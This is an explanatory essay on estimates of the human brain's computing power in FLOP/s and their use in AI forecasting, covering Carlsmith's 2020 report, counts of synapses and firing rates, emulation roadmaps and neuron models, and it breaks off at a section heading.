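# The computing power of the human brain, and how to test whether a machine matches it

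## What does it mean to give the brain a figure for computing power?

Researchers estimate the computing power of the human brain to compare brains with computers, usually because they want to judge when machines could think as well as people. They mostly express it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Published estimates range from about 1e12 operations per second (a 1 followed by 12 zeros) to more than 1e21, and careful authors disagree even about what such a figure would measure.

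In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent, and he declined to call any such number the brain's "equivalent". Estimates have not converged since. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives figures from 8.6e16 to 6.24e18 FLOP/s, depending on the calculation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s by convention, as a rough yardstick, and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

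### The argument behind the figure

Interest in the figure comes mainly from forecasting. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, dated human-level AI largely by the year in which hardware would catch up with the brain. Written out in full, this computing-equivalence argument has four premises:

1. Computation can do every cognitive task that the human brain can do.
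2. That computation has a size: some number F of FLOP/s is enough for it.
3. Computers reach F at some date, at a price that somebody will pay.
4. Suitable software exists by that date or follows soon after.

If all four premises hold, machines match people at roughly that date. Neuroscience bears almost entirely on premise 2. Researchers gather evidence about F by counting the brain's signals, measuring its energy use and internal communication, comparing parts of it with working machines, or building simulations to find out how much biological detail matters. Records of chip performance and prices bear on premise 3. Evidence about premise 4 has to come from what AI developers have managed to build with the hardware they had, and how long it took them. Premise 1 is partly a philosophical question.

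The argument depends on premise 4 more than its simple form suggests, and Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that the premise needed a separate defence. In machine learning, developers get their software by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On his best guess of 1e15 FLOP/s, premise 3 was already true in 2020. A V100, a graphics chip then priced at around $10,000, performed about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan, at about $1 billion, performed 4e17 FLOP/s. He did not predict from this that human-level AI was imminent, because the hardware to run such a system can be available when the means to create it are not.

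The premises are also hard to test separately. If a computer with F FLOP/s fails to do what people do, either F was too low or nobody has found the right software, and an observer cannot tell which from the failure alone.

### The parts of the brain that the estimates count

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Dendrites branch off its body and take in signals from other neurons, and a single long extension, the axon, carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many branches, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses.

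Pumps in the neuron's membrane maintain different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell, so the voltage inside is normally around -70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise this to a threshold of about -55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the next cell, moving that cell's voltage towards or away from its own threshold. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and the most common way of estimating the brain's computing power begins by counting these events.

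Modellers usually summarise the size of a synapse's effect on the receiving neuron in one number, the synaptic weight. In the simplest models, a synaptic event takes about one FLOP, which adds the weight to the neuron's running total. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think that much of learning and memory consists of these changes.

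Some chemicals spread through brain tissue and alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Some pairs of neurons exchange current directly, through channels called gap junctions. The brain also contains glia, cells that scientists long thought only supported neurons but that may play some part in processing information. A model that omits these processes and cells may lack something that thinking depends on. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the question of which biological details a faithful model needs is central and unresolved.

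The standard count, given in the review article *The uniqueness of the human brain*, is 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glia. Of the neurons, 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, puts the number of synapses at roughly 1e14 to 1e15. Most authors put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

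Even the neuron count, usually given as 86 billion, is less certain than its popularity suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. But the error in the neuron count is less than a factor of two, and the uncertainty about synapses is about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Neither explains much of the spread in published estimates of the brain's computing power, which is nine orders of magnitude or more. The larger disagreement is about how much calculation to assign to each neuron and each synaptic event.

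Better instruments would help with that, but perhaps not enough. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who treated a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an early computer chip, as if it were a brain. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the standard analyses of neuroscience revealed structure in the data without giving a meaningful description of how the chip processes information. With so little evidence about the brain, an expert's view depends heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out.

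### Operations, memory and the movement of data

A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Neurons do not hold numbers in that format, so every FLOP/s figure for a brain depends on translating neural activity into floating-point operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* acknowledges that any such translation is approximate.

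Operations per second are also only one limit on a computer. A processor sits idle if the machine cannot store the numbers it needs or deliver them in time. If each synaptic weight takes up about one byte, the brain's synapses hold 1e14 to 1e15 bytes. A V100 has about 3e10 bytes of memory, so ten V100s would supply 1e15 FLOP/s, but storing the weights would take some 3,000 to 30,000 of them. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation in the 2000s, lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes that his synaptic weights required, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between processors have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

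Carlsmith's figures assume a machine with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep all its arithmetic units busy. This assumption isolates one quantity for study, but it means his figures alone can't show whether a particular computer could do the brain's work. Forecasters who take F from such a study and then look up the year in which some supercomputer reached F have not checked whether that machine's memory and connections were adequate.

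### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith explains what his estimates are meant to show by comparing them to an estimate of how many bricks a bridge needs. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only example available is an old bridge at the same spot. The builder can count the bricks if the old bridge is made of brick, or try to work out how many bricks could replace that much steel if it is made of steel. Either way, the builder may conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough.

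The builder has not learned that 100,000 bricks is the minimum, since a cleverer design might need a tenth as many. The old bridge doesn't show the limits of bridge-building either. Nobody can say how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge without specifying what the comparison is for.

The three readings support different forecasts. If F is enough, a computer with F FLOP/s could match a person, provided the right program exists. Only if F is the minimum can we conclude that no machine will do so before hardware reaches F. If the true minimum is far below F, machines could overtake people with far less than F FLOP/s, and a forecast that treated F as the minimum would be too late. It is also easier to find evidence that a given amount of computing power is enough, since one adequate model shows it, while showing that the amount is necessary means ruling out every method that needs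 less.

Authors easily shift between these readings. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, needed a figure for the computing required by the hardest tasks to automate. It cites Carlsmith as estimating that the brain "does the equivalent of" 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP in a year. It then raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result, 1e24 FLOP a year, as a minimum. Carlsmith's judgement was about how much computing is probably enough, but *GATE* treats it first as an equivalence and then as the basis for a minimum. The model allows for two orders of magnitude of error in either direction, which may well cover the resulting error, but Carlsmith's evidence does not establish a minimum.

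### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith began his study expecting to find an agreed meaning for "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain", but came to doubt that there was one. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups.

If the figure concerns task performance alone, it is the smallest number of FLOP/s that can do the brain's tasks by any method. A task is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. Whether the system is conscious doesn't matter. This definition is clear, but the brain gives only indirect evidence about the minimum, because its methods may not be the most efficient ones. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's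 methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. In that case, brain data would be good evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

*Performance in a brain-like way.* One can instead ask how much computing power a model needs if it must do the tasks and also resemble the brain inside. This makes neuroscience directly relevant, but somebody has to decide how much resemblance to require. A program might copy the division of labour between the two hemispheres but use an alien and very efficient method within each, and few people would call that a model of the brain. At the other extreme, hardly anyone thinks that a model must track single molecules. Carlsmith finds no principled place to stop between the two, and he shows that the same problem arises with a computer chip. A model that reproduces the way a 6502 chip plays the video game *Donkey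 Kong* could imitate the chip's transistors, only its logic gates, or only its larger components, and each choice requires a different amount of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues build the choice into their definition of a brain emulation, which must reproduce the brain's internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

*Performance by a system that people could find.* Here the figure is the computing power needed to run a system that some realistic process of research or training would produce, such as the first one that human engineers will build. This definition is the most useful of the four for forecasting, since a program that exists only in principle has no practical use. It is also the furthest from anything a neuroscientist can measure. Estimating the figure requires knowing which research programmes lead to which abilities, and with what data, and anyone who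 knew that would have little need to use the brain as a guide.

*Analogy with engineered computers.* It is hard to quote a speed for a brain as we do for a chip, because "operation" has no fixed meaning outside a particular design. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it passes spikes through synapses, and the philosopher Paul Thagard got 1e21 calculations per second by counting proteins as processors. Carlsmith sees more promise in another version, which defines a device's computing power as the fewest FLOP/s that could do any useful task a programmer of unlimited skill could program the device to perform. This gives the right answer for a V100, about 1e14 FLOP/s. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person through talk and books surely counts, but rewiring their synapses one by one perhaps does not, since at some point the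 programmer is building a new device.

One way to check all of these is to apply them to a machine whose speed is known. If a simulation of a V100 has to match the chip down to its transistors, it needs far more than the 1e14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. A very detailed brain model could overstate the brain's computing power in the same way. This is some reason to lean towards the lower estimates, but how far to lean depends on whether the brain, like the chip, has a level of organisation above which the fine detail stops mattering.

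### Whether computation can do it at all

Every estimate of F takes premise 1 for granted. Carlsmith assumes it without defending it, for ordinary rather than quantum computers, and notes that scientists widely share the assumption. Some thinkers reject it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), held that human intelligence depends on having a body and a practical feel for situations, which no set of explicit rules can capture. The physicist Roger Penrose, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see that certain statements are true even though no fixed procedure they could trust would prove them, and that understanding therefore cannot be computation.

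Dreyfus was arguing against programs made of hand-written rules, so his objection applies less directly to systems that learn from examples. If Penrose's argument worked, no digital computer could match the brain, however fast it was, so no value of F would exist. Most critics reply that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and that nobody has shown that human mathematicians are consistent or can know that they are.

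The estimates require only that enough arithmetic can reproduce the brain's outputs from its inputs, whatever happens in between. Premise 1 can therefore be true even if, as critics more commonly object, the brain is not a computer because it has no central clock, works in parallel, and uses noisy, partly analogue signals. Meteorologists, for example, use arithmetic to predict the weather, although the atmosphere does none. The differences between brains and computers do affect the size of F. If the chemistry and geometry of neurons readily produce a result that takes a digital machine thousands of operations to imitate, then F is thousands of times larger than a count of synaptic events would suggest.

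## How many operations per second does counting the brain's signals give?

The most common estimates of F, the computing power enough to match the brain, come from counting the signals that pass between neurons and multiplying by the number of operations needed to model each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. His version gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Counting signals leaves out nearly all of the chemistry inside a neuron. The justification is that a process inside a cell can influence behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out. A model that receives the same signals as the cell and sends the same ones therefore does the cell's work, even if it summarises or ignores everything else. Carlsmith adds up the cost of such a model in three parts:

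total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling includes the effect of a spike at a synapse and the process that determines whether the receiving neuron fires, but the signal count covers only the effect at the synapse. Carlsmith finds it plausible, though not at all clear, that 1e17 FLOP/s would also cover firing and learning, and that gap junctions, glia and the other mechanisms would add little. Because the parts add together, one that requires as much computation as the synapses only doubles the total. A part has to require many times more than the synapses to change the order of magnitude, and the computing inside single neurons is a leading candidate.

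### The calculation

For the synapses, the formula is:

synaptic FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

The low estimate uses 1e14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per event, which gives 1e13 FLOP per second. The high estimate uses 1e15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOPs per event, which gives 1e17. The synapse count accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude between them, the firing rate for one, and the FLOPs per event for two.

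The range reaches its ends only if all three factors are at their highest or all are at their lowest, so values near the middle are more likely if the errors in the factors are independent. They may not be independent, because, as Carlsmith points out, the brain's energy supply might not support many synapses per neuron and a high firing rate at once. That would make the top of the range harder to reach.

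The synapse count comes from multiplying roughly 1e11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Synapses are hard to count precisely because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and because they start to decay soon after death.

### How often neurons fire

Neurons in slices of human cortex have briefly reached 453 spikes per second. Average rates in living animals are far lower, mostly between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these measured averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of neurons in one visual area of the cat's brain fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

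Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, avoided the electrode problem in 2003 by estimating the firing rate from the cortex's energy supply. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, he relied on brain scans showing that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Each molecule of glucose yields around 30 molecules of ATP, the compound that powers the pumps in a neuron's membrane. After a spike, the pumps use about 2 billion ATP molecules, by Lennie's estimate, to move sodium and potassium back across the membrane. He estimated that spiking uses only about 13 percent of the cortex's energy. Divided among the 19 billion cortical neurons he assumed, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

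Lennie then reran the calculation with values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, and still got only 0.94 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. The rates of 100 or 200 per second that several well-known estimates assume would be possible only if Lennie had greatly overestimated the energy a spike uses.

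The argument is weaker for the brain as a whole, because Lennie's figures describe the cortex, which contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Some cell types elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are known to be active. Carlsmith nonetheless uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second for every synapse. The neuroscientists he consulted tended to use somewhat higher rates. Anthony Zador used 1 per second and Konrad Kording used roughly 10. Carlsmith treats 10 as possible but thinks it is too high. The table shows the result for each rate, using the full range of synapse counts.

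| Average spikes per second | FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per event | FLOP/s at 100 FLOPs per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| 1 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e16 to 1e17 |
| 10 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| 100 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e18 to 1e19 |

### What one synaptic event costs

The argument for counting only one FLOP per spike is that a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the synaptic weight only has to be added. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units pass on graded numbers. But those numbers resemble firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the comparison suggests fewer than two operations per spike.

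The addition does not have to be precise. Published estimates of the information in one synaptic weight range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and one estimate for a neuron's voltage is six to seven bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. This difference matters when comparing the total with a computer's rating because, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, each halving of precision makes a chip two to four times as efficient. A chip can therefore perform 8-bit operations considerably more efficiently than the 64-bit operations by which supercomputers are usually ranked.

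Some features of synapses could raise the number of operations needed. Synapses are unreliable, and the chance that an arriving spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the synapse. A program can imitate this with few operations by drawing random numbers, unless the brain controls the randomness in some complicated way, which the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers an open question. Synapses also contain molecular machinery that nobody fully understands, and some of it may affect signalling.

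The third complication is timing. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so the effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds, and whether that neuron fires can depend on how these effects overlap. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) assumed that this 20-millisecond response takes at least 40 FLOPs per event. Carlsmith is not sure what Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought that a model could summarise the time course easily or leave it out. Carlsmith sets his upper value at 100 FLOPs to leave some margin above Sarpeshkar's figure.

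The number of FLOPs per event is the least well supported of the three factors. Lennie's argument gives a physical reason to doubt high firing rates, and researchers can in principle count synapses with microscopes, but no comparable measurement supports 100 FLOPs per event over 30 or 1,000. The choice of 100 reflects a judgement about how much a simple model might be missing.

### Counting events or updating every synapse

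The estimates so far assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps, often of one millisecond, and update every synapse at every step. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second, that comes to 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, or 1e18 to 1e19 FLOPs per second if each update takes 10 FLOPs. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would raise the total tenfold.

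The same synapses receive only 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second, so the counting method alone changes the estimate by three to four orders of magnitude. Nearly all the extra operations are for synapses that are inactive at the time. A synapse that receives one spike per second and responds for 20 milliseconds is active 2 percent of the time.

Counting events is valid if a program can skip the quiet periods without losing anything. It can do this for a quantity that fades along a known curve, because it can wait until the next spike and then use one calculation to find how far the quantity has fallen. The shortcut fails if a synapse keeps changing between spikes in ways that no simple formula describes, as might happen in some of the processes behind learning. Carlsmith assumes that the shortcut works for ordinary transmission and warns that his totals could rise by a few orders of magnitude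 if he is wrong.

In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues combined the two approaches in a large cortical simulation, updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. For a whole human brain at one-millisecond steps, this scheme would require 1e14 neuron updates per second, about as many as there are synaptic events. Neurons are far fewer than synapses, but they need updating much more often than they fire, so a modeller cannot assume that synapses account for most of the computation.

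### How the level of detail changes the total

The widest set of estimates in the literature also uses the time-step method. It comes from a roadmap for whole brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They listed levels of detail at which a computer might reproduce a brain. For each level, they multiplied the number of items to track by the FLOPs per item and the steps per second.

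| What the model tracks | Items | FLOPs per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Electrical activity in parts of neurons | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 1e19 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
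| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The total grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Twelve come from the number of items, three from the work per item, and thirteen from shorter time-steps. A model of single molecules needs so many operations largely because its time-steps must be short enough to capture movements that last a millionth of a billionth of a second.

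In an informal poll, participants at the workshop that led to the roadmap favoured a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and small-molecule concentrations, which corresponds to 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that the attendees were a highly selected group. They were also judging how much computation it takes to emulate a brain, not just to do its tasks, so their range and Carlsmith's can both be right.

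In the row for spiking neurons, the factors multiply to 1e19, not the printed 1e18, an apparent slip that Carlsmith also noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", so the 1e18 is not a measurement of the brain. Precision mattered little for their purpose. They were estimating when sufficient hardware would arrive, and on the trends they assumed, needing ten times as much computing power delayed that date by only about five years.

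### The published estimates and why many of them agree

Most of the other published figures come from simpler calculations. The table below draws on the reviews by Carlsmith and by Sandberg and Bostrom. It includes estimates by people already mentioned and by the mathematician John von Neumann, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as an earlier estimate that Bostrom made alone.

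| Author and year | Unit counted | Assumption responsible for the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann 1958 | Signals per nerve cell | 1e10 cells with 14 yes-or-no signals a second each; no separate count of synapses | 1e11 bits/s |
| Merkle 1989 | Synaptic events | 1e15 synapses, 10 spikes per second | 1e16 operations/s |
| Freitas 1996 | Synaptic events, as bits | 1e13 synapses, 10 spikes per second, 64 bits to one FLOP | 1e12 FLOP/s |
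| Bostrom 1998 | Bits carried by synaptic events | 100 spikes per second, 5 bits each | 1e17 operations/s |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Calculations at connections | 1e14 connections, 200 calculations per second each | 2e16 calculations/s |
| Thagard 2002 | Protein molecules | Every protein counts as a processor | 1e21 or 1e23 operations/s, depending on the reviewer |
| Kurzweil 2005 | Calculations within synaptic events | 1,000 calculations per event | 1e19 calculations/s, as an upper bound |
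| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | Items in a model, at every time-step | The level of detail | 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s; workshop favoured 1e18 to 1e25 |
| Sarpeshkar 2010 | FLOPs within synaptic events | About 50 FLOPs per event, 5 spikes per second | 6e16 FLOP/s, as a lower bound |
| Tegmark 2017 | Synaptic events | 1e15 synapses, 1 spike per second | 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith 2020 | FLOPs within synaptic events | 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s; 1e15 more likely than not enough; under 10 percent that more than 1e21 is needed |

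Several of these results lie between 1e15 and 1e17, but they don't independently confirm one another. Merkle, Freitas, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Tegmark all multiplied a synapse count by a rate, and none measured either quantity. If we assume one spike per second and one operation per event for all five, each estimate reduces to the synapse count its author started with, which ranges from 1e13 to 1e15. The agreement shows that they relied on similar textbooks. As Carlsmith says, if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

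Merkle did try to check the count another way. He estimated how much energy the brain uses to send spikes along its fibres and how far a spike travels between one synapse and the next, then calculated how many synaptic events that energy could support. He got 2e15 per second, with a range of 1e13 to 1e16. This is better evidence because it doesn't multiply a synapse total by an assumed firing rate, and it roughly agrees with the upper end of Carlsmith's count. But it supports only the number of events, not the number of FLOPs each event needs, which is more uncertain.

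The estimates far outside the cluster come from counting something else. Von Neumann's figure is low because he treated each nerve cell as a single channel and didn't multiply by its synapses. Thagard's is high because he counted proteins. His arithmetic is also doubtful, because in the passage that Carlsmith quotes, he multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 1e17 instead of 1e20.

Reviewers sometimes report the same author's estimate differently. Thagard's is 1e21 in Carlsmith's review and 1e23 in Sandberg and Bostrom's. Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, which counts the possible states of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, is 1e21 in the first review and 1e28 in the second. The 1e28 figure is the top of the often-repeated range of 1e12 to 1e28 in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which warns that some of the estimates it lists "do not appear superficially credible".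 The spread in published estimates therefore comes partly from how reviewers convert units and partly from disagreement about the brain.

### Figures in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent authors have mostly taken their number for the brain from earlier work. *GATE* took 1e15 from Carlsmith and adjusted it upwards. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites Carlsmith as a precedent for estimating the size of future AI populations from their basic operations, but cautions that this requires some sense of what the different numbers mean.

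*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes its 1e16, the middle of a range from 1e15 to 1e17, from a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert and from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The roadmap's own levels jump from 1e15 to 1e18. The values 1e16 and 1e17 appear among the older estimates it reviews, such as Kurzweil's, which assumes 200 operations per second at every synapse, and Bostrom's, which assumes 100. To the extent that the 2026 paper's figure depends on those estimates, it relies on rates that Lennie's energy argument makes very hard to defend. The choice directly affects the paper's results, which are given as numbers of brains. It calculates that all of humanity's present energy use could power 2e25 FLOP/s of AI computing. That is 2 billion brains at 1e16 FLOP/s each, but 20 billion at 1e15 and 200 million at 1e17.

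The figures in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) are new calculations. The paper models the brain as small spheres of connected neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. Its largest result, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, is based on an estimated storage capacity of about 7.5e18 bytes. It assumes that the brain processes this entire store every 50 milliseconds and that each FLOP involves three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output. Dividing the storage in bits by 3 × 64 × 0.05 gives the published figure.

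The result therefore depends on the storage estimate, which is extreme. It assumes that neurons can distinguish moments as little as 5.4e-44 seconds apart, the Planck time, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. By the paper's formula for precision, the Planck time gives only about four times as many bits as a resolution of a trillionth of a second, because stored bits grow with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable moments. The paper increases the estimate more by assuming that the spheres nest inside one another in four layers and that each layer multiplies the storage. Without the nesting, the paper's conservative storage estimate is 8.24e15 bytes, and the same division gives about 7e15 FLOP/s. The two storage estimates give answers that differ by a factor of about 900, and the paper offers no measurement of a real brain to decide between them.

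The paper's second calculation is the familiar signal count, and it gives 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, roughly one for each synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. That last factor is a neuron's maximum firing rate, limited only by the time it takes to produce a spike and recover from it. The paper cites Lennie's 2003 article for the brain's energy budget, but Lennie estimated that an average of 13 spikes per second would use up the whole body's energy supply. With average rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, which is almost exactly Carlsmith's range at one FLOP per event.

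## How much computing does a single neuron do?

The synaptic count leaves out how thousands of incoming signals determine whether a neuron fires. This process is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Estimates of the synaptic count span four orders of magnitude, while those for models of a firing neuron span eleven, from about 100 FLOP/s per cell to about 1e13. Neurons are far fewer than synapses, but models update them so often that even a simple neuron model may take as many operations as all the synapses on the cell.

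### Neuron models from simple to detailed

The simplest widely used model of a neuron is the unit of an artificial neural network, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Under one common rule, ReLU, the output equals the sum if it is positive and is zero otherwise. The output represents a firing rate, not individual spikes.

An integrate-and-fire model does produce spikes. It represents the cell by a single voltage V, which follows this equation:

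τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

I is the current flowing in through the synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance. Incoming current moves V up or down, and V then leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest, at a speed that depends on τ (typically about 25 milliseconds). When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The model leaves out the cell's shape and the ion channels that generate a real spike. In its basic form, it also fails to reproduce some common behaviour. For example, many cortical neurons fire quickly when a stimulus begins and then slow down. Eugene Izhikevich's version adds a second variable to capture such effects, and takes 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond.

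Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model describes how the spike arises. Sodium channels let charge into the cell, potassium channels let it out, and the gates of both open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. One equation tracks the voltage and three track the gates. In its usual single-compartment form, the model still treats the neuron as a point, so every synapse acts on the same voltage, wherever it is on the cell.

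Multi-compartment models add back the neuron's shape by dividing the dendrites and cell body into many short segments. Each segment has its own voltage and channels, and the model calculates the current between neighbouring segments. These models still leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

| Model | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
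| ReLU unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire and Izhikevich models | 5 to 13 | 5,000 to 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 1,200 | 1.2e6 | about 1e17 |
| Detailed multi-compartment model | 1e10 | 1e13 | 1e24 |

Carlsmith took his figures for how much computing the spiking models need from Izhikevich's 2004 comparison. Carlsmith's figure for the multi-compartment model, which Etay Hay and colleagues built in 2011, is a very loose estimate.

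The totals also depend on how often the program runs the equations. Some integrate-and-fire networks need steps of a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how their neurons synchronise, which would multiply the computation by about 1,000. A program might instead reduce the total by gathering inputs over many steps and calculating the resulting spikes together. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate includes firing, appears to count 1,200 FLOPs only when a neuron spikes. At one spike per second, this method lowers the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 1e17 to 1e14.

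Simple models predict real spikes fairly well under some conditions. In a review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, simplified models accounted for 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters had removed the tissue from the animal and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where most of the disputed computing would take place.

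### A deep network trained to copy one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published in 2021 by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They used Hay's multi-compartment model, which describes a large pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the model random patterns of spikes through 1,278 input channels and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict both from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

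Ordinary fully connected networks did not fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to successive stretches of the input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because spikes are rare, a high AUC can still come with many false spikes. If a neuron fires once a second, there are 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about ten false spikes for each real one.

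Most of the difficulty in copying the detailed model came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. These receptors open fully only if neurotransmitter binds to them while the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could copy it.

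Carlsmith calculated how much computing the seven-layer network needs. In each millisecond, the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiply-and-add steps, where 35 is the number of time-steps that each filter spans. Each of the other six layers performs 128 × 35 × 128. The total is about 9 million steps per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron. If all 1e11 neurons needed such a network, the brain would need 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's best guess of 1e15. The network still needs much less computing than the model it copies, and ran about 2,000 times faster.

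### Does the neuron need such a large copy?

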